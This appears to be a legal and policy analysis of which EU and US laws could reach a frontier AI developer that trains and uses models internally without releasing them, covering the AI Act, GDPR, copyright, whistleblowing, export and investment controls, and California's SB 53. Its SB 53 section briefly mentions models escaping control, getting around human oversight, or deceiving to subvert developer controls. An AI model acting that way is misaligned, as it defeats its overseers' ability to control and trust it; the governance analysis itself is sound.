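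The Commission would need a different law to pursue an executive for breaking the model duties, because Article 101 covers only providers, which for these models are nearly always companies. Personal liability could be a serious threat to the head of an AI company, who probably wants to travel to Europe for conferences and recruiting. Warning European customers away would have no effect on a developer that has none, though the Commission might have some influence over European research partners and investors.

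### Pressure from the US government

European regulators have sometimes needed American help even with basic steps. The Italian commissioner Guido Scorza said in April 2025 that he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview of its fine, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. France has reportedly approached the same agency. Such cooperation is largely voluntary, and Solomon expected it to become harder under the Trump administration, which has described foreign sanctions on American technology companies as unfair or politically motivated.

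Clearview has particular reason to expect protection from the US government, which had reportedly awarded it $9 million in contracts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement is among its top clients. A leading AI developer might expect at least as much support if the government considers its models strategically important.

However, politics doesn't explain most of Clearview's record. Italy, Greece and France fined the company in 2022, more than two years before the current administration took office, and the Greek consulate's attempt at delivery had failed by September 2024. The main obstacle was that American courts don't collect foreign fines, whoever is president. American pressure also hasn't stopped the Commission from preparing its reported cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

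The risk of a dispute with Washington may affect which cases the Commission chooses. A dispute could be worthwhile if it changes how a company treats millions of European users, but it is harder to justify for a €15 million fine that the Commission has little chance of collecting.

### Losing access to the European market

Under Article 93, the Commission can keep a model off the European market without an American court's help, including by ordering its withdrawal or recall. The Act defines those two terms only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Both orders would presumably work similarly for a model.

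Such an order costs nothing to a company that never sells in Europe, but it could cost a company that plans to sell there much more than any fine. Suppose the invented developer thinks it has a one in five chance of selling in Europe from 2030, at a profit of €1 billion a year. A one-year delay would cost it €200 million on average, or 13 times the maximum fine. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell a product eventually, so it has the same reason to care about its future relationship with the Commission.

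But the threat is weaker than these numbers make it seem, because Article 93 orders apply to models, and the Commission can't use them to ban a company from the market for its past conduct. An unpaid fine from 2028 would not by itself justify blocking a different model in 2032. The developer could ignore the Act for years, then appoint a representative, write the required documents and assess the new model's risks before launching it. It would probably have to pay the old fine once it had European customers, but €15 million would be a minor cost of entering the market.

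The Commission could be stricter if the company had ignored its duties while training a model and then wanted to release that same model in the EU. Even so, a court might not accept that blocking the model is necessary once the company has fixed what it can.

European governments and businesses might also want the product. If a developer built something as valuable as Safe Superintelligence hopes to, keeping it out of Europe could hurt European users more than the developer, and both sides would know that. The Commission's threat to keep a model out is most credible when the model is useful but replaceable, because European customers could switch to a competitor.

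The threat of an order to keep a model off the European market would not deter a company that can make money from the model without selling anything in Europe. For example, a developer could become very rich by using its model to trade shares in New York.

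## Other European law that applies without a market release

Several other European laws could apply to such a developer even if it releases nothing. They can apply because of whose data it trains on, where it keeps copies of its model, where its staff work or who buys its shares.

| Law | Trigger | What authorities could learn or stop | Does it concern the model's danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Handling personal data through an office in the Union, or monitoring people there | Sources of training data and safeguards; they can ban processing or order deletion | Only through security, if the model contains personal data |
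| Copyright | Copying protected works in the Union | Rights holders can seek evidence, injunctions and damages in court | No |
| Whistleblower protection | A work-related report of a suspected breach of EU law | Whatever the reporter knows; a report stops nothing by itself | It can |
| Export control | Sending controlled technology out of the Union | Destination and end use; they can block the transfer | Yes, for weapons and military uses |
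| Investment screening | A foreign investor buying into a company in the Union | Ownership and technology; they can block the deal or impose conditions | Partly, as a matter of national security |
| Merger control | A takeover, usually above revenue thresholds | Business plans and internal documents; they can block the deal | No |
| Conditions on computing sites | A contract or grant of computing time | The size and purpose of the project; the operator can refuse access | Only if the terms cover it |

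### Whether the GDPR covers training

The GDPR protects people who are in the Union, whatever their nationality. Under Article 3(1), it covers processing of personal data "in the context of the activities" of a company's establishment in the Union, even if the computers are elsewhere. If the ten engineers in Paris collect or filter training data, the GDPR almost certainly covers that work. If they only use the finished coding assistant, it covers the personal data they type in, but the original training in California has little connection to their office. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice connected Google's search engine to a Spanish office that sold its advertising because the advertising made the search engine profitable, but a developer with no revenue has no such connection.

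Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the Union if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. The invented developer offers nothing, so it would be covered only if copying Europeans' posts from the internet to train a model counts as monitoring. Recital 24 describes monitoring as tracking people online, including possible later profiling. The European regulators' guidelines on territorial scope add that not all online collection of personal data qualifies, and that the company's purpose matters. A developer that collects text to teach a model grammar, facts and programming isn't trying to track particular people.

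The October 2025 ruling in Clearview AI's British case, now under appeal, supports the opposite argument, because the tribunal interpreted monitoring to include automated collection and storage of data that someone might later use for profiling. A large collection of forum posts might fit that description. But Clearview's purpose, identifying people, is very different from that of ordinary language-model training, so training alone probably isn't monitoring. A developer that used its model to predict how named people in Lyon would vote or spend their money would find it much harder to argue that it wasn't monitoring them.

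Renting servers in Finland doesn't by itself bring an American developer under the GDPR. But the Finnish operator has its own duties, because it processes personal data for a customer. The Finnish regulator could question the operator about those duties and perhaps order it to stop the processing.

### What a data protection regulator could do

In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position on AI models. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024*, which covers both development and deployment. "Development" there means all the stages before deployment, according to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, so the opinion applies whether or not a model is released.

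Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. The EDPB later decided that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, so regulators must assess each case. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to reveal personal data through either its parameters or its answers. The assessment depends partly on who can use the model. A model open only to employees faces fewer likely attacks than a public chatbot, so a developer that doesn't release its model can show anonymity somewhat more easily.

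If the GDPR applies, a regulator can inspect the company's premises, order it to provide information, and ban its processing of personal data temporarily or permanently. It can fine a company with no revenue up to €20 million, slightly more than the AI Act allows. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* also lists erasure of unlawfully processed data as a possible measure. In serious cases, the regulator could order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, if partial erasure is impossible and the order is proportionate.

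But companies can often defend their training. Most rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their reasons for using the data against the effects on the people concerned. In May 2025, a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that AI developers can rely on this ground. *AI in EU Law* (Hacker, 2026) still assessed these changes as proposals in March 2026. The changes wouldn't affect the GDPR's territorial test in Article 3.

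Even a deletion order would depend little on how dangerous the model is. The regulator would have to justify it by what the company did with people's data, and the developer could train an equally capable model on a cleaner dataset. Under the opinion, if unlawful training produced an anonymous model, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use, provided that use involves no personal data.

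The GDPR and the AI Act overlap mainly on security. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data against theft and normally to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. If a model contains personal data, theft of its weights is arguably such a breach. A developer under the GDPR might therefore have to secure a model and report its theft, even if it has no duties for that model under the AI Act. This is an inference from the opinion, and these GDPR duties wouldn't address other risks, such as the developer's own staff using the model to write malware.

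### Training abroad on European works

Which country's copyright law applies depends mostly on where the copying happens. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) concludes that the law of the country where training takes place governs it under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which decides whose law applies to such disputes. Developers can therefore train in countries with more lenient rules.

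Google described the rule slightly differently at the Court of Justice hearing in *Like Company v Google*, according to Andres Guadamuz's account in IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*. It argued that courts should apply the law of the country where the claimant sought protection, in this case Hungary, but that Hungarian law couldn't cover training elsewhere. Under either version, a developer that copies European novels onto servers in California and trains there would mainly be subject to American copyright law.

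The AI Act is meant to reach further than copyright law. Recital 106 says that the duty to have a copyright policy should apply even if the data mining takes place outside the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that this is to stop providers from gaining a competitive advantage "in the Union market" by using laxer rules abroad. But the recital applies to providers that place models on that market, and a company that sells nothing there gains no such advantage. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, treats this as a conflict between copyright, which depends on where a model is trained, and the AI Act, which depends on where it is made available. The conflict hardly arises for a developer that releases no model in the EU, because neither covers its training in California.

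Members of the European Parliament have discussed stronger copyright rules, but these wouldn't necessarily cover developers that release no model in the EU either. *Copyright and wrong*, a set of slides on recent copyright developments, summarises the proposals in a report led by the German member Axel Voss. The proposed rules would also apply once a company places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

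### The rulings in Luxembourg and Munich

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) traces the case to a Hungarian website's article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary, and Gemini added details that weren't in the article, including the size of a pool. The publisher sued over both the chatbot's answers and the training of the models.

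In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and in his view training isn't an "online use" of a press publication. He added that EU law generally permits training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining. That exception covers works the developer can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out.

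The opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to give judgment. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His advice on when a chatbot's answers infringe publishers' rights matters less here, because an unreleased model doesn't answer questions from the public.

German courts have been less favourable to developers. In a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors, as Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports. The court held that a model copies a work when it memorises it in its weights, before it produces any output. Most German and international scholars agree, but Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*,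 notes a minority view that memorisation isn't reproduction. Hacker contrasts the ruling with *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which a London court took a different approach to an image model.

GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* calls this the first major European ruling that unlicensed training on protected music can infringe copyright even when it takes place outside the EU. The court accepted jurisdiction over acts in the United States, but only collecting societies can use this route, and only where there is a link to a German case. Accepting jurisdiction doesn't necessarily mean applying German copyright law to those acts. The court also found that models on German servers infringe copyright if they have memorised protected works.

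The finding about German servers matters most for a developer that releases nothing. If the hypothetical developer kept a copy of its model in Munich and the model had memorised song lyrics, the copy could infringe copyright even if nobody in Germany used it. Copying training data onto servers in Finland would also come under EU copyright rules. The developer could avoid both problems by keeping its data and models in California.

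Rights holders rather than regulators would usually have to bring the case, and they would find it hard to prove. GEMA was able to show that ChatGPT had memorised lyrics by asking it for them, but nobody outside the hypothetical developer can prompt its model, and the company hasn't published a summary of its training data. A rights holder with enough initial evidence could ask a European court to order disclosure, but might need an employee to supply that evidence. If the rights holder won, the court could award compensation, stop the copying or order the deletion of infringing copies in its country. These remedies would protect songwriters and wouldn't depend on how dangerous the model was.

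### Protection for staff who report a danger

An engineer in Paris can give the AI Office information that the Office may have no power to demand from the company. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937) to reports of infringements of the Act. The AI Office opened its online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model provider can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with the Office. The Directive's protection for reports about the AI Act started on 2 August 2026.

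The Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders. An employer can't dismiss or demote someone for a protected report. If it takes action against the person afterwards, it has to prove it had another reason. Reporters aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They can report to the authorities without telling the company first. Protection for going to the press is narrower and applies, for example, when there is an imminent danger to the public or the authorities have failed to act.

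Staff at a developer that releases no model may report conduct that turns out to be legal. The Directive still protects them if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach it covers. Covered breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. Suppose an engineer reports that the developer trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, used it in Paris and never notified the Commission. Lawyers disagree about whether this breaks the AI Act, so the engineer's belief that it does would be reasonable, even if a court later decided otherwise.

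Protection under the Directive would be less certain if the model were unavailable in Europe and the engineer reported only that it had helped design a dangerous virus in tests in California, because this might not breach EU law. France's whistleblower law fills much of this gap because, since 2022, it has covered information about a threat or harm to the public interest, even if no one has broken a rule. Germany's law is tied more closely to particular kinds of breach, so an engineer in Munich might have less protection than one in Paris for the same report.

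The developer's staff in California could also send information to the AI Office, but a European court couldn't do much for them if they lost their jobs for doing so. They would depend mostly on American law for protection.

A whistleblower's report gives the AI Office no new powers over the company, though it might help justify a request for information. It could also alert a data protection regulator or the American authorities. Unlike most of the other laws in this section, whistleblower protection can bring information about the danger itself to Europe.

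### Export control

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2021/821) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Sending a file out of the Union counts as an export, and so does making it available electronically to someone outside. A developer that trained its model in Finland and copied the weights to California would be exporting them.

Exporting the weights of a general-purpose AI model from the EU probably wouldn't need a licence. The Commission updated the list of controlled items in November 2025, adding quantum computers and some advanced chips and chip-making equipment, but the updated list had no entry for such weights.

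Under Article 4 of the regulation, an unlisted item still needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence. Finland could use this rule to stop the developer sending a dangerous model to a weapons programme.

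This is one of the few European rules that could restrict a model because of what it might help people do. But it controls the transfer, so the developer could keep using the model in Finland. It also doesn't apply to a model that never leaves California or to exports from the United States, which are matters for American law.

### Foreign investment in European companies

Investment screening lets governments examine foreign investments that could threaten security or public order. It might cover an American fund's investment in a Paris laboratory, even if the laboratory never releases a model, but it doesn't cover the same fund's investment in a Californian developer, because that company is outside the Union.

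In France, an investor from outside the EU needs approval to take control of a company doing sensitive research, including some AI research, or to acquire more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted one. The government can ask about the investor and the technology, block the investment or attach conditions. It could, for example, require the company to keep certain research in France or restrict the investor's access to it. Such conditions might protect a model from theft or foreign control, but the government can't use them to supervise every experiment the company runs. An investor that buys a 5% stake normally doesn't need approval.

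The current EU regulation on foreign investment screening, from 2019, mainly helps national authorities cooperate and doesn't require every member state to screen investments. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on a replacement that would require every member state to screen certain investments in sensitive fields, including AI, starting 18 months after it enters into force.

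This screening covers investment into the EU, so it wouldn't apply to a German carmaker that buys shares in the invented American developer. In January 2025, the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Such a review might reveal the carmaker's investment in a secretive laboratory, but the recommendation isn't binding and doesn't create a power to stop the deal.

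### Mergers

The Commission normally reviews a merger only if the companies involved have enough revenue. One of the main tests requires at least two of them to each have more than €250 million in revenue in the Union, so a developer with no sales usually falls outside it. An investment, such as Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, counts as a merger under EU law only if it gives the buyer control or decisive influence.

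Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an American AI developer, shows how a deal can escape merger review when the developer has little European business. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and obtained the right to use its technology. The Commission considered this a merger, and seven member states asked it to investigate. They withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina* (2024) that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Germany has a separate threshold based on the price of a deal, but its competition authority concluded that it couldn't review this one because Inflection didn't have substantial operations in the country.

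Some member states can still call in smaller mergers for review and refer them to the Commission. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips, and the Commission approved the purchase in December 2024. During a merger review, the Commission can demand internal documents, which might reveal a lot about an unreleased model. But the Commission reviews mergers for harm to competition, so it couldn't block one simply because the model was dangerous. It also can't use merger review to examine a developer that stays independent.

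### Conditions on the use of computing sites

The operator of a computing site can set conditions on its use before any product exists. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that runs Europe's public supercomputers with member states, already does this. It mainly serves users in the Union and associated countries. Applicants for computing time must describe their projects, so EuroHPC learns what they want to do before they start.

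However, few developers could train the largest models this way. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed for the 16-bit calculations common in AI training, they would together reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. The invented developer's 3 × 10^26 operations would take about a year, and no company is likely to get all of a public supercomputer's capacity for that long.

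Europe's planned "AI gigafactories" could change that. In January 2026, the EU amended the EuroHPC rules to support these much larger sites, each planned to have around 100,000 advanced chips. A site with chips as fast as JUPITER's could complete the same training run in about three months. Governments that help pay for a site could require developers doing large training runs there to test for safety, protect the weights or notify the AI Office. Such conditions could address the model's danger directly, even if the developer never released it. But they would apply only to companies that chose to use the site, and a company with billions of dollars can rent chips elsewhere.

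Private operators set their own terms. At the speed assumed for JUPITER, the invented developer would need about 73,000 chips to finish its run in 120 days. A Finnish cloud company that rented them out would know how many chips it had supplied and for how long, so it could estimate the training computation quite well without seeing the model. No general rule in EU law requires the company to report the run to the AI Office, and the Office can't demand the figures from it under Article 91, which covers only model providers.

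## Laws that apply to training or internal use, and proposals to change the EU test

Unlike EU law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies because of the models they train, so it can cover a company that has released nothing. The law has been in force since January 2026, and a company's revenue affects how much it has to do.

### Who comes under SB 53

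AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text of the law, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer that has started training qualifies if it intends to use that much computation. The invented developer therefore became a frontier developer on 1 April 2026, the first day of its run, although its training didn't pass 10^26 operations until 11 May.

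The definition in California's SB 53 doesn't mention customers, a launch or a connection with the state. A court would presumably want some connection, and the developer's staff in California provide one. California's training compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act but fall outside SB 53.

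Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and follow it. Several parts of the framework concern models that the public never sees. The company must describe how it:

- reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company;
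- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it.

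A large frontier developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential.

SB 53 covers more developers than the AI Act does in one respect, but it gives the state much weaker powers. Developers set their own risk thresholds and safeguards. California can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't let officials test the model or order the developer to stop using it.

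The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury if it is aimed at subverting the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The cyber incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 probably did not qualify, because no injuries were reported.

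### The invented developer's duties in California

The hypothetical developer has no revenue, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. The table compares its duties with those it would have after a year with revenue above $500 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | No revenue | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use | No | Yes |
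| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a model | Only if it releases the model | Only if it releases the model, but with risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel |
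| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Because the company lacks revenue, it is exempt from both duties that deal directly with internal use. It is also exempt from the civil penalties, so it would break the law by hiding an incident but would owe no penalty under SB 53.

The whistleblower rules are easier to enforce, because employees can sue, ask for an injunction and recover their legal fees. These rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only writes training code might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect them.

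The revenue test is meant to exempt small companies, but it also exempts well-funded ones with no revenue. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but would avoid the heavier duties if it still has no revenue. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review this test by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A test based on spending or funds raised would fit that aim better, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

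The revenue counted under SB 53 doesn't have to come from selling AI. If a developer earned $600 million in 2027 by trading shares with an unreleased model, it would probably be a large frontier developer in 2028. The law doesn't define gross revenue, so interest might count too, but a company would need about $12.5 billion on deposit at 4% interest to earn $500 million a year. A large group also can't avoid the test by keeping its best model in a subsidiary with no sales, because affiliates' revenue counts.

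### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. They bring the Act close to California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules.

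New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. It can therefore apply to a model that is developed in New York but never released. The computation threshold is again 10^26 operations.

The important amendment for the invented developer changed the definition of a large frontier developer. The original definition depended on computation, but the final one uses the same $500 million revenue test as California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The change excludes a company with no sales, which the original test could have covered. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

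### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress has not overridden either law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that none of the main attempts to override state AI laws so far was a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state law.

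An act of Congress would be a more serious threat, and SB 53's own terms give federal law priority where the two conflict. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have blocked some state rules on AI developers for three years, possibly including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The block would not have applied after deployment, so rules about training and internal use were more likely to be blocked than rules about finished products.

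The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July with sponsors from both parties, would regulate internal use directly. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Both conditions must hold, so the invented developer would still avoid most duties however much it spent. But if interest counts as revenue, a well-funded company could meet the revenue condition without a customer, since $2 billion at 4% earns $80 million a year.

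The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's training or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act clearly provides this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on a fresh finding. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, so defying an order for two days could cost the hypothetical developer more than the EU's €15 million maximum fine.

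In exchange, the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. In November, Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast. The publication expects the debate to continue in a Democratic House from January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

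### Proposals for internal use in Europe

Much of the policy work on internal use deals with what companies and governments should do, whatever the AI Act requires. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, proposes that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before staff start using them, restrict who can use them and for what, monitor that use, and share some of the results with governments. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is mainly about the United States. It recommends that the US government evaluate more internal systems and help companies protect them from theft and sabotage.

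The ideas in both works could be written into law, though neither work is a plan to amend the AI Act. SB 53 already contains a light version of the Apollo programme, with a company framework and confidential reports to the state.

Pistillo instead argues that the AI Act already covers internal use. If he is right, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice would have to evaluate their internal models for the ability to automate AI research, which the Code treats as a source of systemic risk. Recital 110 of the Act also mentions the risk of models training other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have thresholds for this ability in their own safety policies, so for them the main change would be outside supervision of work they have already promised to do.

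The July 2026 amendments postponed some duties and gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, but they left the market test for models unchanged, so the text of the Act still does not settle the question.

### New guidelines or a court ruling

New guidelines would be the quickest way to change the EU test. When the AI Office consulted on the current guidelines in 2025, it expected them to change over time. The Commission could restore its earlier position that the exclusion for harmless internal uses never covers a systemic-risk model. It could also define when a process is "essential" to a product and explain how the research exclusion applies to a model that writes code for its successor.

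Commission guidelines would tell companies when to expect enforcement, but they wouldn't change the law. If the articles don't allow internal use to count as placing a model on the market, a court will ignore guidelines to the contrary. The Commission also couldn't use guidelines to cover a developer with no contact with Europe. It can change the computation threshold by itself, but that power covers how models are classified and doesn't extend to the Act's scope.

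A ruling by the Court of Justice would bind the Commission and every national court, and could settle whether recital 97 brings internal use under the Act. But the Court answers the questions in the case before it, and the first case may well involve a company that already sells models in Europe. Such a ruling could leave open whether the Act reaches a company with no European sales. The Court could also reject the Commission's reading and remove even the limited coverage of internal use in the current guidelines.

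### What an amendment could do

Only an amendment could replace the market test. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to report on it by 2 August 2029 and to propose changes if necessary. The Commission can propose changes sooner, and the Act was amended in July 2026.

The timing would depend on how controversial the change was. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the 2026 amendments took about eight months. If the Commission made a proposal straight after an August 2029 report, new rules could enter into force between spring 2030 and late 2032.

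Lawmakers could choose among several triggers. The table applies three possible ones to the invented developer.

| Possible trigger | Ten engineers in Paris use a model trained in California | Model trained in Finland, used only in California | Model trained and used only in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own use in the Union | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Training in the Union | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
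| Training anywhere | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Applying the Act to models that developers use only internally would need the least new drafting, because the Act already covers AI systems put into service for the developer's own use. Lawmakers could extend "putting into service" to systemic-risk models in Articles 2(1)(a), 3(3) and 3(11). They would also have to narrow the exclusion in Article 3(63), or a developer could still argue that its coding assistant runs on a model "used for" development. They would also need to drop duties that make little sense for a secret model, such as publishing a summary of its training content.

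Even the broadest test for when the AI Act applies wouldn't help the Commission collect a fine in the United States or give its inspectors access to servers in California.

### Whether the Union has the power

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. The article does not give the Union a general power to regulate dangerous things. In *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on items such as parasols and ashtrays in cafés did nothing to help trade. Opponents of an amendment to cover models nobody sells could argue that it would also do nothing to help trade.

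The best legal reply is *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), a data protection case in which the Court held that a law based on this power doesn't need an actual link with trade between member states in every situation it covers. A law that mostly regulates models on the market could therefore also cover some that never reach it. The AI Act already relies on the same legal basis to cover systems that companies build for their own use.

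Supporters can also point to the risk of fragmentation. If France and Finland adopted different rules for large training runs, a developer working in both countries would have to follow both sets, and Article 114 is a recognised basis for preventing such obstacles. But the obstacles must be likely, and the argument would be stronger if some member states were preparing such laws.

These replies work well for use or training in the Union, but much less well for a model trained and used only in California, because its link with the European market would be little more than the harm it might do there. Article 352 of the treaty gives the Union a reserve power for goals that its other powers don't cover. Every member state must agree to use it, so one government could block the law. European controls on nuclear material, which apply even when nobody is selling it, rest on a separate treaty, Euratom.

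American lawmakers have a similar problem, because Congress relies largely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by covering models "made available or used" in that commerce. A European amendment could also cover models that companies use for business in the Union.

### Conflict with Washington and research leaving Europe

A rule covering training anywhere in the world would almost certainly cause a dispute with the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises several writers on how far European rules can reach. Anton Leicht argues that Washington treats control over American AI development as a strategic imperative, and that countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people use AI. Christoph argues that companies can satisfy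 European rules with extra documents for European customers while changing little elsewhere. Iradukunda replies that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will probably use them worldwide instead of making a separate European version.

Iradukunda's reply doesn't help much with the hypothetical developer, because it assumes that a company wants to sell in Europe. A company with no such plans has little reason to accept European rules as a global standard. The EU would also have few allies. Among the 20 jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

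Supporters of a broader rule can answer that the harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model wouldn't stop at the American border, and that American lawmakers also claim wide reach. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a large enough model, which could include a French laboratory with American customers. The EU and the United States could reduce duplication by accepting each other's reports. Similarly, SB 53 allows California to let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. But Washington may not want to cooperate with the EU on rules it considers illegitimate.

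A narrower rule covering use or training in the Union would avoid most of this conflict, but companies could escape it by moving the work elsewhere. The invented developer could bar its Paris engineers from using the model or transfer them to London. It could also train in Texas instead of Finland. The Union would then lose jobs and expertise, and the AI Office would lose its legal connection to the model.

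The size of this loss is hard to predict. Schwab and colleagues count no EU company as a frontier developer under California's 10^26 threshold as of July 2026, because outside estimates put Mistral, the leading French AI company, below it. Mistral also sells its models, so it already has duties as a provider. American companies with European offices are therefore the most likely to move work out of Europe, but the exemptions for scientific research and early development could still cover much of those offices' work.

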